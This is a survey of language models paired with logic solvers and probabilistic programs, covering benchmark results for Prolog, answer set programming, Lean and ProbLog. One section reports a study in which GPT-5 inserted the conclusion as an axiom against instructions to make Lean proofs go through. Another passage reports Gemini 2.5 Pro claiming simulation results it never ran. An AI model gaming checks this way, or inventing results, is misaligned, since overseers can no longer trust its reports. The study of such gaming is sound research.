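This mistake is easy to make because the words "people with a badge can open the pharmacy" all appear in the original sentence. The solver now derives that Ana can open the pharmacy and answers "uncertain" about Tom's badge. Both answers are wrong, although every step of the derivation is valid. The code runs without an error, so it doesn't trigger the repair step.

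### The first systems

On average over five benchmarks, Logic-LM raised accuracy by 39.2% compared with the same models answering directly, and by 18.4% compared with chain of thought. The gains were uneven. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. GPT-4 solved 19.6% of them with Logic-LM and 35.1% with chain of thought. Only a third of Logic-LM's translations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer.

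*LINC* (Olausson, Gu et al., 2023) had a language model translate each problem into logic ten times, ran every translation through the solver Prover9 and took the most common answer. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of short, computer-generated rules, GPT-4 scored 98.3% this way, 26 points more than with a chain of thought. Its accuracy stayed near 100% at every reasoning depth up to 5, the benchmark's maximum. StarCoder+, a far weaker open model, scored 10 points higher with the solver than GPT-4 did with a chain of thought.

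This gain came from the solver rather than the formal notation. When Olausson and colleagues had the models write the same formulas but do the deduction themselves, the models did no better than when they answered directly.

On FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in natural English, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the solver and 75.3% with a chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the solver's failures came from unstated premises. In one problem, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. Prover9 returned "uncertain" on whether Harry gained knowledge, because no premise made Harry a person. A chain of thought easily fills such gaps. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) reports the same advantage on FOLIO, where ordinary chains of thought drew on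 outside facts, such as that the tennis player Djokovic is an athlete. Strictly, conclusions should follow from the stated premises alone, but most readers would also use such facts.

Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024), in *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, tried to get both benefits. Their prompts had the model write Prolog, with comments stating what the problem left implicit. If the code failed, the model tried again. One puzzle asks for a four-digit number whose digits strictly decrease and add up to 20. The last digit must be odd, one digit must be four times another, and the middle digits must differ by more than 3. Using chain of thought, GPT-4 answered 9731, claiming that 3 is four times 1. In Prolog, it only had to write down the conditions and note in a comment that the first digit cannot be 0. The solver searched the possibilities and returned 9821, the only number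 that fits.

With Prolog, GPT-4 and two weaker models all scored above 98% on problems that require tracking a walker's position through a list of moves. Another 55 problems, written for the study, had tangled conditions but easy arithmetic. GPT-4 did poorly on these in text alone and much better with Prolog.

### Where the gain shrinks and where it persists

These systems paired a solver with models that could not write long chains of thought. Reasoning models can, which makes them a stronger alternative to using a solver. Ni and colleagues tested this on AR-LSAT with an improved pipeline. The model first drafts several plans in plain language and writes one program from each. Every question has exactly one right option, so the system discards any program that yields none or more than one. It then chooses an answer by vote among the results of the remaining programs. With GPT-4 and 20 programs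 per question, discarding the invalid programs alone raised accuracy from 45% to 78%. This check works only when the problem is known to have a single answer, as exam questions do.

They then ran newer models, with ten programs per question:

| Model | Chain of thought | With solver | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1% | 80.0% | +30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% | +10.8 |
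| Kimi K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% | −0.2 |

The solver helped the weakest model most and did not help the strongest, even though the solver version got ten attempts and chain of thought got one. Ni and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did clearly better with the solver than with the same number of chain-of-thought attempts. However, they state that every call was limited to 2,048 output tokens, which would have left little room for long chains if the limit applied to that comparison.

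The solver's advantage was much bigger on problems that require a large search. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models from 2025 write programs for an exact solver, read its output and revise the code if necessary. The table compares accuracy with and without the solver.

| Type of problem | Five models alone | Five models with solver | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro with solver |
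|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest ZebraLogic puzzles | 65% | 89% | 75% | 97% |
| New grid puzzles, up to 12 × 12 | 24% | 71% | 32% | 98% |
| Unconventional Sudokus | 8% | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Planning with disguised names | 64% | 73% | 84% | 98% |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 85% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the 12 × 12 grids alone and all of them with the solver, using about 25,000 tokens either way. With the solver, it used those tokens to describe the puzzle instead of trying possibilities, and as grids get larger, the description grows much more slowly than the number of possibilities. The solver did not always help. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from 81% to 73% on the planning problems, and the average for conflicting rules fell slightly.

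By late 2026 the strongest models solved nearly all of the standard ZebraLogic puzzles without help, so a solver can no longer add much there. But running code still helped every model a great deal on HyperLogic-Hard, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter easily solves the long ProLong deductions, where the best reasoning models did little better than guessing. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) similarly reports that frontier models' weakness at composing several conditions shrank with scale but did not vanish, while their weakness on combinatorial problems remained severe.

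### Programs that run but describe another problem

On the grid puzzles and Sudokus in Ishay and Lee's study, the reasoning models' first attempts included 360 programs with syntax errors and 233 that ran but gave a wrong answer or none. After revision, 18 programs had syntax errors and 231 ran but gave a wrong answer or none. Some of those 231 had syntax errors at first, so revision did repair some mistakes of meaning. But nine in ten of the remaining failures were programs that ran and described the wrong problem.

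The same model also decided when to stop revising. Of the results each model accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model.

A valid proof can also hide a bad translation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked whether models exploit this. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, which tests deductions of three to five steps. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean and then prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks only the proof, not the translation. There were four conditions:

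- In the baseline condition, the model wrote axioms and proof together and chose its own answer.
- In the directed condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran twice, once for "true" and once for "false".
- The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.
- In the two-stage condition, the model first wrote the axioms and then, in a separate step, proved the conclusion from them. The instructions forbade changing the axioms in the second step.

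In the first three conditions, 87–99% of the Lean code compiled. In the baseline condition, the two models correctly answered 85–87% of the FOLIO problems whose code compiled and 70–72% of those from Multi-LogiEval. When they answered "true" or "false", they were right 94–98% of the time, because they usually answered "uncertain" when no proof worked.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in these three conditions. A model that bent the axioms to fit the answer it had to prove should often have proved the same conclusion both true and false. This happened at least once on 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, mostly because the problems themselves were faulty. At most four cases remained after the faulty problems were removed.

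Accuracy fell to between 59% and 76% in the two-stage condition, and the two models failed in different ways. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instructions, and in more than half of those it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. You can see this immediately by comparing the code from the two steps. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms, but it mistranslated premises in the first step, which produces code that doesn't look wrong.

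One FOLIO problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a rule that connects winning at a place with winning at the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about Tokyo as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was then trivial and the answer, "true", was correct, so neither the score nor Lean could reveal the mistranslation. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, could not finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", which was marked wrong.

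Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether the translations were faithful, and it missed some errors that the researchers found by hand. The finding therefore rules out frequent, crude gaming by two models from 2025, but it is little evidence of how many subtle mistranslations went undetected.

The set-up can strongly affect the quality of the translation. Fuciarelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2Prolog*, translated simple English sentences into Prolog and checked whether queries then gave the right answers. GPT-5.2 scored 95% when it received all the sentences at once with a short instruction. Translating one sentence at a time, adding grammatical instructions to the prompt, or doing both lowered the score to between 32% and 74%. A translator working one sentence at a time can easily pick "likes" in one place and "is fond of" in another, which Prolog treats as unrelated.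 The researchers' own rule-based program, which used no language model, scored 88%.

Training can reduce the errors. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to use a solver. When the training rewarded formulas logically equivalent to the correct ones, the model answered 97.2% of the problems correctly, and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent. Without that reward, the figures were 91.2% and 80.6%, so at least one problem in ten had a right answer from a wrong formula. The reward requires a correct formula for comparison, which is available for generated problems but not for a contract or a medical record.

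When the rules are fixed, people can write them once and leave only the facts to the model. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) does this for three tasks, including deciding whether evidence is hearsay and whether patients qualify for a clinical trial. An expert defines hearsay as, roughly, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. The model reads the case and records whether each condition holds, and a reasoner applies the definition. Across eleven models, this beat prompting with examples. It is also much easier for a lawyer to check each recorded fact against the text than to check a page of formulas.

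### Choosing a solver

A general assistant also has to recognise which questions to send to a solver. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) uses a small program, rather than the language model, to make this decision. The language model, Phi-4-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The program replaces each word of a question with one of twelve types, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. It then matches the pattern and sends the question to an arithmetic evaluator, an algebra solver, a logic engine or, for word problems, the language model.

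The router answered 98.3% of the test questions correctly. The best baseline, which had the model write and run a Python program for each question, scored 72.0%. An agent that could call the same solvers as the router scored 58.7%.

| Type of question | Router | Model writing Python | Agent calling the solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Algebra | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| Logic | 100% | 16% | 59% |
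| Word problems | 93% | 88% | 5% |

The agent had the tools but often did not call the logic engine, or wrote calls to the algebra solver that did not run. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the result matters most for small devices.

The test had only 100 questions, 25 of each type. The types were easy to tell apart because each came from a dataset with its own style, and hand-written patterns also sorted every question correctly. Part of the lead came from giving the model 512 tokens for each word problem. With 30 tokens, the router's overall score was 78.0%.

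Routing is harder when every question is a logic problem. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a router that picked the intended solver out of three for 86% of 500 mixed problems. It chose correctly for all the puzzles about order and assignment, but for only 85% of the FOLIO problems. The choice of solver also affects the translation. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) cites a controlled comparison of the same three solvers in which the share of translations that ran varied considerably, and accuracy varied with it.

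### What exact logic cannot represent

Even a perfect translation and a perfect solver can give a bad answer if the logic does not suit the problem. For example, Prolog treats statements it cannot prove as false, while first-order logic leaves them open. Prolog's approach is right for a railway timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run, but dangerous for a patient's allergies, because some may be missing from the record.

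Rules with exceptions cause more trouble. In first-order logic, "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict one another once the premises include a particular penguin. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the solver can then prove anything. Seven of the faulty FOLIO problems had contradictory premises, which is why Lean accepted proofs of both the conclusion and its negation.

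Rewriting the rule as "every bird that is not a penguin flies" removes the contradiction, but the solver then has to prove that a bird is not a penguin before it can conclude anything about it. Answer set programming, the formal language in Ishay and Lee's system, handles this directly:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement. Given only that Ada is a bird, the solver concludes that Ada flies. If someone adds that Ada is a penguin, the solver no longer concludes that she flies. This cannot happen in classical logic, where adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion.

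Ishay and Lee measured the effect of this difference. On problems with default rules and exceptions, where guessing scores a third, the models averaged 59% alone and 93% with answer set programming. With a constraint solver based on classical logic they averaged 36%, worse than with no solver, and most of their answers were "unknown". Exact logic can therefore handle exceptions if someone has listed them, although classical logic handles them poorly.

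Conflicting sources are harder to handle. Suppose a museum's website says that it opens on Mondays and a notice on its door says that it does not. In classical logic, taking both as true is a contradiction. Answer set programming can treat each as a default that holds unless the other does, which gives two consistent sets of conclusions, one with the museum open and one with it closed. A cautious reader accepts only what holds in both sets, so the question stays unresolved. A rule that notices outrank websites would settle it, but someone has to supply that rule. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that instead relaxes some of the constraints when they do not lead to a single answer.

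Ranking sources also does not combine their evidence. A notice ranked above the website, a recent visitor and the ticket office still prevails when all three contradict it. Answer set programming lets the author assign a penalty to each broken rule, then searches for the set of conclusions with the lowest total penalty, so three weak sources can together override a strong one. But the author has to invent the penalties, and the result is a preferred set of conclusions, with no indication of how likely it is to be true.

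Some ordinary sentences have no good translation into the solver's logic. "Most herons eat fish" is weaker than "all herons eat fish" and stronger than "some herons eat fish". With "all", the solver concludes that a heron named Ada certainly eats fish, and with "some", it cannot conclude whether she does. Either translation drops the share of herons that eat fish and how many herons anyone observed.

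## How well do models handle uncertain premises, and what does a probabilistic program add?

A probability expresses how often a rule holds more precisely than "all" or "some". If nine herons in ten eat fish, then Ada the heron eats fish with probability 0.9, as long as we know nothing else about her. The calculation gets harder when several uncertain statements bear on the same conclusion. Older language models did this badly. The best reasoning models now do it almost perfectly when the problem is small and every number is given, but they are less reliable when the evidence is verbal. A probabilistic program calculates exactly, but its answer depends on the accuracy of the probabilities people give it.

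### Adding up possible worlds

ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen presented in 2007, is a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. Suppose that on a given night a house has a burglary with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and that either one sets off the alarm:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
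query(alarm).
```

The rules work exactly as in Prolog. The number in front of a fact is the probability that the fact is true, independently of the others. Two uncertain facts give four possible worlds:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of this world | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Rings |
| Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Rings |
| No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Rings |
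| No | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Silent |

The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it holds, so the alarm rings with probability 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.28. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would count the world with both events twice.

Suppose the alarm has rung and the owner wants to know whether there was a burglary. ProbLog drops the world in which the alarm is silent. The remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.28, and those with a burglary make up 0.10 of it, so the probability of a burglary is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 0.36. If the owner then hears on the radio that there was an earthquake, only the worlds with probabilities 0.02 and 0.18 are left, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

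Rules can be uncertain too. If earthquakes set off the alarm only 70% of the time, the programmer writes `0.7::alarm :- earthquake.`, and ProbLog treats this as an exact rule with an extra hidden condition that holds with probability 0.7. The alarm then rings with probability 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.23.

A Bayesian network describes the same situation as a diagram. An arrow runs from each cause to the alarm, and a table lists the alarm's probability for every combination of causes. We can use the network to infer effects from causes or causes from effects. We can also lower the probability of one cause after learning that another explains the alarm (called "explaining away").

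### Problems that state every number

*Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tested whether models can answer such questions from text. It introduced BLInD, a benchmark that describes networks of two to ten events with made-up names such as "orange event" and random probabilities. Answering each question requires using every event in its network. The test had 100 questions for each network size, and an answer counted as correct if it was within one percentage point of the true probability.

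They compared five methods. The simplest, asking only for the answer, gave GPT-4 an accuracy of 14% at best. With chain of thought, the model did everything in text. In the other three, it wrote Python arithmetic for a formula it had worked out itself, a Python simulation, or a ProbLog program. The simulation draws each event at random, causes before effects. In the alarm example, it would simulate thousands of nights and count how many of those with an alarm also had a burglary.

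| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4, six to ten events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 12% | 22% | 29% | 12% |
| Python arithmetic | 19% | 40% | 48% | 24% |
| Python simulation | 46% | 87% | 94% | 91% |
| ProbLog | 62% | 89% | 98% | 97% |

GPT-4 had trouble working out which products of probabilities to add up, and their number grows quickly with the size of the network. It made no mistakes at any size when asked only to list the probabilities or the links between events. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since accuracy on large networks was still only 24% when Python did the calculations. A simulation or a ProbLog program only has to describe how the events depend on one another, which GPT-4 could already do.

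BLInD allows each event at most one direct cause, so it never tests explaining away, as in the alarm example. *QUITE* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses networks with up to three causes per variable, taken from published work on medicine, car insurance, storm forecasting and other fields. A language model rewrote their probability tables as varied English sentences. The test set has 230 questions about ten networks, with an average of 27 premises each.

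GPT-4 Turbo answered 37% of the questions correctly, but only 3% when it received them without the premises, so it was not recalling the networks from training. When Schrader and colleagues had models reason in text, the models did reasonably well at best on reasoning from cause to effect and mostly failed at the other two kinds. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model that they had trained to write ProbLog, answered 54.5% correctly and handled all three kinds. This is the best evidence from that period that models are weak at backward reasoning, but the scoring was so strict, requiring a match to about one part in ten thousand, that a model that reasoned correctly but rounded along the way was marked wrong.

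Most of Mistral's failures were translation errors, and 29% of its programs did not run. When it was given a correct translation of the premises and only had to translate the question, it reached 87%. Without special training, GPT-4 Turbo wrote ProbLog programs that failed to run 76% of the time, but four in five of those that ran gave the right answer.

A second version of QUITE replaced the numbers with phrases such as "almost no chance". On this version, the trained Mistral had a typical error of 32 points and GPT-4 Turbo with chain of thought had one of 34, neither much better than the 36 points that always answering 50% would have given. Two thirds of Mistral's programs did not run and were counted as answers of 50%.

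### What reasoning models changed

None of those models was a reasoning model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared open models with their reasoning switched on and off. In one test, a model had to identify which of eight invented kinds of protein a sample belonged to. It was given the starting probabilities and the exact behaviour of six experiments, then chose experiments, saw the results and updated its probabilities. With reasoning off, the models' final probability for the true kind was at least 30 points lower than an exact Bayesian calculator's. With reasoning on, the newer models came very close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the calculator throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

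A harder version had no formula for the answer because its hidden quantities could take any value in a range. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method needed. Without tools, it wrote as though it had run a simulation and reported invented results. With Python, it wrote a sound simulation and matched the Bayesian calculator. Longer reasoning could not have replaced the program here, since writing out thousands of random draws in text is impractical.

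Problems are a little less like textbook exercises when the model must estimate the probabilities from data. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past cases, each with some yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. Separately, they asked for the best decision given the cost of each kind of mistake. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors when reasoning with one feature or none. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five, mainly because the estimated probabilities were inaccurate.

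Some of those errors were defensible. In the benchmark, the outcome depended only on how many features a case had, but the prompt did not mention this. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers as though each combination of features had its own probability, the loss fell. Anyone writing a probabilistic program would face the same choice, because they have to decide which features matter and how before the program can calculate anything.

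### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Many uncertain questions, such as whether a film will do well, have no exact answer to compare with a model's. We can still check whether the model's probabilities obey the laws of probability. If a model gives "it will rain tomorrow" 60%, it should give "it will not rain tomorrow" 40% and "it will rain tomorrow morning" at most 60%.

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) introduces a set of 517 uncertain claims, each with a negated, a narrower and a broader version. GPT-4o was tested on 100 of them. In 59% of cases, the probabilities it gave a claim and its negation summed to more than 10 points above or below 100%. It rated the narrower claim as less probable only 66% of the time and the broader claim as more probable 74% of the time. Chain-of-thought prompting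 barely helped. Equal ratings for the original and the narrower or broader claim counted as failures, which makes the results look somewhat worse.

Simple violations have since become rarer in larger models, though not everywhere. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never rated two things together as more probable than one of them alone. But when the probability should have risen or fallen steadily with the size of a cause, they got the direction wrong in about 30% of cases. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, gave probabilities for a statement and its negation, their sum differed from 1 by 0.12.

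Models can give much more consistent probabilities when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if a candidate wins and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if that candidate loses has spent 1.10 to receive exactly 1. When each question had its own conversation, most models gave probabilities open to such bets in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, so a forecaster who gave both candidates 50% in every two-way race would pass it without providing any useful forecasts.

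The most demanding test covers the models of late 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked the law of total probability, which in the alarm example works like this. The probability of an alarm must equal the probability of a burglary times that of an alarm given a burglary, plus the same product for no burglary:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Potash asked seven models for each of these quantities in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. The models had to use records to infer the uncertain factor, such as whether a news source was careful or which of three faults a machine had. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the sums calculated from its answers for the parts by 1.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9 points.

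All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on the synthetic problems that stated every number. Gaps appeared when the evidence was verbal, as in "most sources are careful", and the claim combined several linked parts. On those problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was comparable to the difference between 50% and 69%. Asking several times and averaging would remove much of GLM 5.3's inconsistency, because its answers scattered around consistent values. Averaging would not help Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly as much, because its gaps persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

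Consistent answers were not always accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error against the true probability was about four times its average inconsistency. Some of that error was unavoidable, because "usually" doesn't specify an exact number. In every model, though, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so checking consistency is an easy way to find answers that may be inaccurate.

### Can these systems express "every" and "some"?

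Goertzel argues that Bayesian networks and Markov logic networks do not effectively cover quantifiers or statements about other statements. This is true of plain Bayesian networks, because their variables stand for particular facts. A network about one house's alarm does not cover the house next door until someone adds more variables.

ProbLog can state a rule about every heron in one line:

```
0.9::eats_fish(X) :- heron(X).
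```

The program makes a separate random draw for each heron. If it lists two herons, "every heron eats fish" has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and "some heron eats fish", meaning at least one does, has probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. ProbLog can calculate both.

A Markov logic network attaches a weight to each formula instead of a probability. Each possible world's score is e raised to the sum of the weights of the formulas that hold in it, and its probability is its share of the total score. Suppose the only formula is "if X is a heron, X eats fish", with weight 2.2, and Ada is a heron. The world in which Ada eats fish scores e^2.2, or about 9, and the world in which she doesn't scores 1, so the probability that she eats fish is about 0.9. With several overlapping formulas, a weight no longer corresponds to any one probability, which makes weights hard to set by hand. The program still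 applies the formula to every heron by making a copy for each one.

In most of these systems, researchers deliberately limited "every" to a finite list of objects. Belle and Marcus describe how the field tried to unify logic and probability by restricting what its languages could express, for example by extending Bayesian networks only to finite sets of objects. It is also hard to write a rule whose conclusion is that some unnamed thing exists. To state that every heron has a nest, the person writing the rule has to invent a name for the nest, such as "the nest of Ada" for a heron called Ada.

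Goertzel's charge is strongest for statements about statements. A ProbLog program can contain the fact that Ann doubts "every swan is white", but the doubted statement is just a label, with no connection to the rules about swans unless the programmer writes one. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026) goes further with the Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network, which combines logical rules with probabilities. The network accepts whole statements as arguments, for example after "should", and its tests include such cases. Statements about all properties, such as "Ann has every virtue that Ben has", exist only in its design. Goertzel therefore identified a real gap in higher-order statements but overstated the gap in quantifiers.

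### Why exact answers become expensive

Ten uncertain yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible worlds, and thirty give about a billion. ProbLog and similar programs avoid listing them all where they can. For instance, when two causes are independent, a single multiplication gives the probability that the alarm stays silent, 0.9 × 0.8.

Shortcuts like this fail when lines of reasoning share facts. Suppose help comes if the alarm rings and the phone line works (0.9), or if the alarm rings and a neighbour is home (0.5). The two routes succeed with probabilities 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252 and 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14. Combining them as if they were independent gives 1 − 0.748 × 0.86, or about 0.36. This is too high, because help comes only if the alarm rings, which has probability 0.28. The correct method treats the alarm as a separate case and gives 0.28 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.27. This is easy with one shared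 fact, but when many routes share many facts, each shared fact can double the number of cases.

No algorithm is likely to remove this cost in general. Suppose we have a set of logical conditions on yes-or-no facts, each fact has probability 0.5, and a rule derives "solved" when all the conditions hold. The probability of "solved" is above zero exactly when the conditions can all hold together. A fast method for computing exact probabilities would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any such set of conditions has a solution, and nobody knows of one. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would be enough to decide this, because it would have to distinguish zero from any positive number. Coppola cites proofs from the 1990s that approximate inference is also hard in this sense.

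Tree-shaped networks avoid the problem because the calculation can be done one branch at a time. All of BLInD's networks are trees of at most ten events, so the near-perfect ProbLog results on it show how well models write such programs, not how well the solver handles large ones.

Larger problems need approximations. Simulation works well for common events. For example, 10,000 simulated nights would typically put the alarm's probability within half a percentage point of 28%. It works badly when the evidence is rare. If the evidence is a one-in-a-million event, the program has to discard almost every night it simulates. Coppola's system uses belief propagation, in which neighbouring parts of the network repeatedly exchange estimates until these settle. The method is exact on trees. On networks with loops, the estimates usually settle in practice but are not guaranteed to.

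General rules add work before any calculation starts. In a program that lists a thousand objects, a rule that mentions three has up to a billion copies, one for each combination, so Coppola's system creates only the copies relevant to the question.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

Someone had to supply the probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 in the alarm program. The problems in BLInD and QUITE state probabilities in numbers or words, but ordinary premises do not. For everyday judgements, the obvious source of probabilities is a language model, because its training data includes a great deal of text about events such as burglaries and earthquakes.

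In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compared models' everyday judgements with people's. They took 105 items from COPA, an older test of common sense that pairs each premise with two possible effects, and split them into 210 inferences such as "A drought occurred in the region, so the crops perished". For each inference, 25 to 30 people rated how likely the conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each inference 30 times.

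The models agreed with people about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely. For conclusions in between, the models avoided the middle of the scale, although a second group of people reproduced the first group's ratings well there. Models that push 50% towards 10% or 90% would be a poor source of numbers for a probabilistic program, because the calculation matters most for middling probabilities.

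Their answers also varied much less than people's. That finding is harder to interpret, because the human ratings came from 28 people with different experiences, while each model gave all 30 of its answers itself. The human ratings aren't ground truth, either. Typical ratings near 50 partly reflect disagreement among the people.

The hybrids of 2026 get their probabilities in different ways. Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026), in *OrLog*, read them directly from the model's scores for its next token. Their system answers searches such as "museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums":

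1. A search engine finds 20 candidates.
2. A language model splits the query into simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".
3. For each candidate and each statement, a model reads the question "True or False?". The relative scores of those two words give a probability, without the model writing anything.
4. ProbLog calculates the probability that the candidate satisfies the whole query, and the system ranks the candidates accordingly.

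Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.95 for being a museum, 0.1 for being in Paris, 0.8 for being in Amsterdam and 0.3 for being an art museum. The probability that it is a museum in Paris or Amsterdam but not an art museum is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) × 0.7, or about 0.55. This treats the two locations as independent, although a museum cannot be in both cities. Treating them as mutually exclusive would give 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.60. ProbLog can express this exclusion, but the calculation reflects it only if the translation into ProbLog includes it.

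Hoveyda and colleagues compared OrLog with asking the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, whether each candidate satisfied the query. With a Wikipedia description of each candidate and the better of two search engines, OrLog's top result was correct for 30.8% of 1,727 queries, against 26.3% for the model alone. The highest possible score was 57%, because the search engine found no correct candidate for the other queries.

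Without the descriptions, OrLog did worse than the model alone, 16.1% against 19.2%. The calculation was the same with and without descriptions, and only the probabilities were worse. The gains with descriptions came mostly from queries with "or", which the model alone tended to treat as "and". They were negligible for queries with only "and". OrLog also produced about 90% fewer tokens, though this count leaves out the descriptions that the model has to read for every statement. The comparison did not include reasoning models, which make fewer elementary errors with "or".

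In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to state its probabilities in words. Their system judges which of two outcomes is more likely in a described situation. The model first lists many factors that could matter, and the system groups them by theme. The system then picks out the factors present in the description and asks the model how strongly each one favours one outcome.

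The simplest way to combine the answers is to multiply them, which assumes that the factors are independent given the outcome. If "dark clouds" and "overcast sky" each make rain 80% likely, the result is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. That is too high, because the two factors are nearly the same evidence. ANCHOR therefore builds a second network in which related factors share a common hidden cause, and averages the results of the two networks.

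ANCHOR, using Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.61 on a test of which of two details people judge to support an outcome more strongly, where guessing scores 0.33. Asking the same model for probabilities directly scored 0.47, and BIRD, an earlier system of the same kind, scored 0.53. Combining factors only by the simple method lowered ANCHOR's score by 0.09, so modelling the overlap between them helped. On six decision tasks, ANCHOR beat every other method that used the same model, but DeepSeek-V3, a larger model answering directly, did better on two of the tasks. These tests mainly measure whether the probabilities put options in the right order, so outcomes given a probability of 0.7 could still happen nine times in ten.

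Coppola's Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network uses a short fixed list of probabilities, with 0.99 for "always", 0.9 for "usually" and 0.5 for "sometimes". If several rules support the same conclusion, the system multiplies their probabilities of failing and subtracts the result from 1, as in the alarm example. It can also reason backwards, inferring from "men are mortal" and "Zeus is not mortal" that Zeus is unlikely to be a man. If nothing supports or opposes a statement, the system returns 0.5, which stands for "unknown".

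The system passed all 44 of its tests, but Coppola wrote them while building it and fixed each failure as it came up, so they show only that the rules work as intended. Coppola did not compare the system with a language model answering the same questions. The numbers from the fixed list are also crude. "Usually" covers both a bus that is late 60% of the time and one that is late 95% of the time, and an answer of 0.5 could mean either no evidence or good evidence that something happens half the time.

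A single probability has that last weakness in every system described here. A probabilistic program can address it by treating the true share of a species that eats fish as unknown. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and s of n observed members ate fish, the probability that the next one does is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This gives 0.83 for 9 of 10 herons and 0.90 for 900 of 1,000 egrets.

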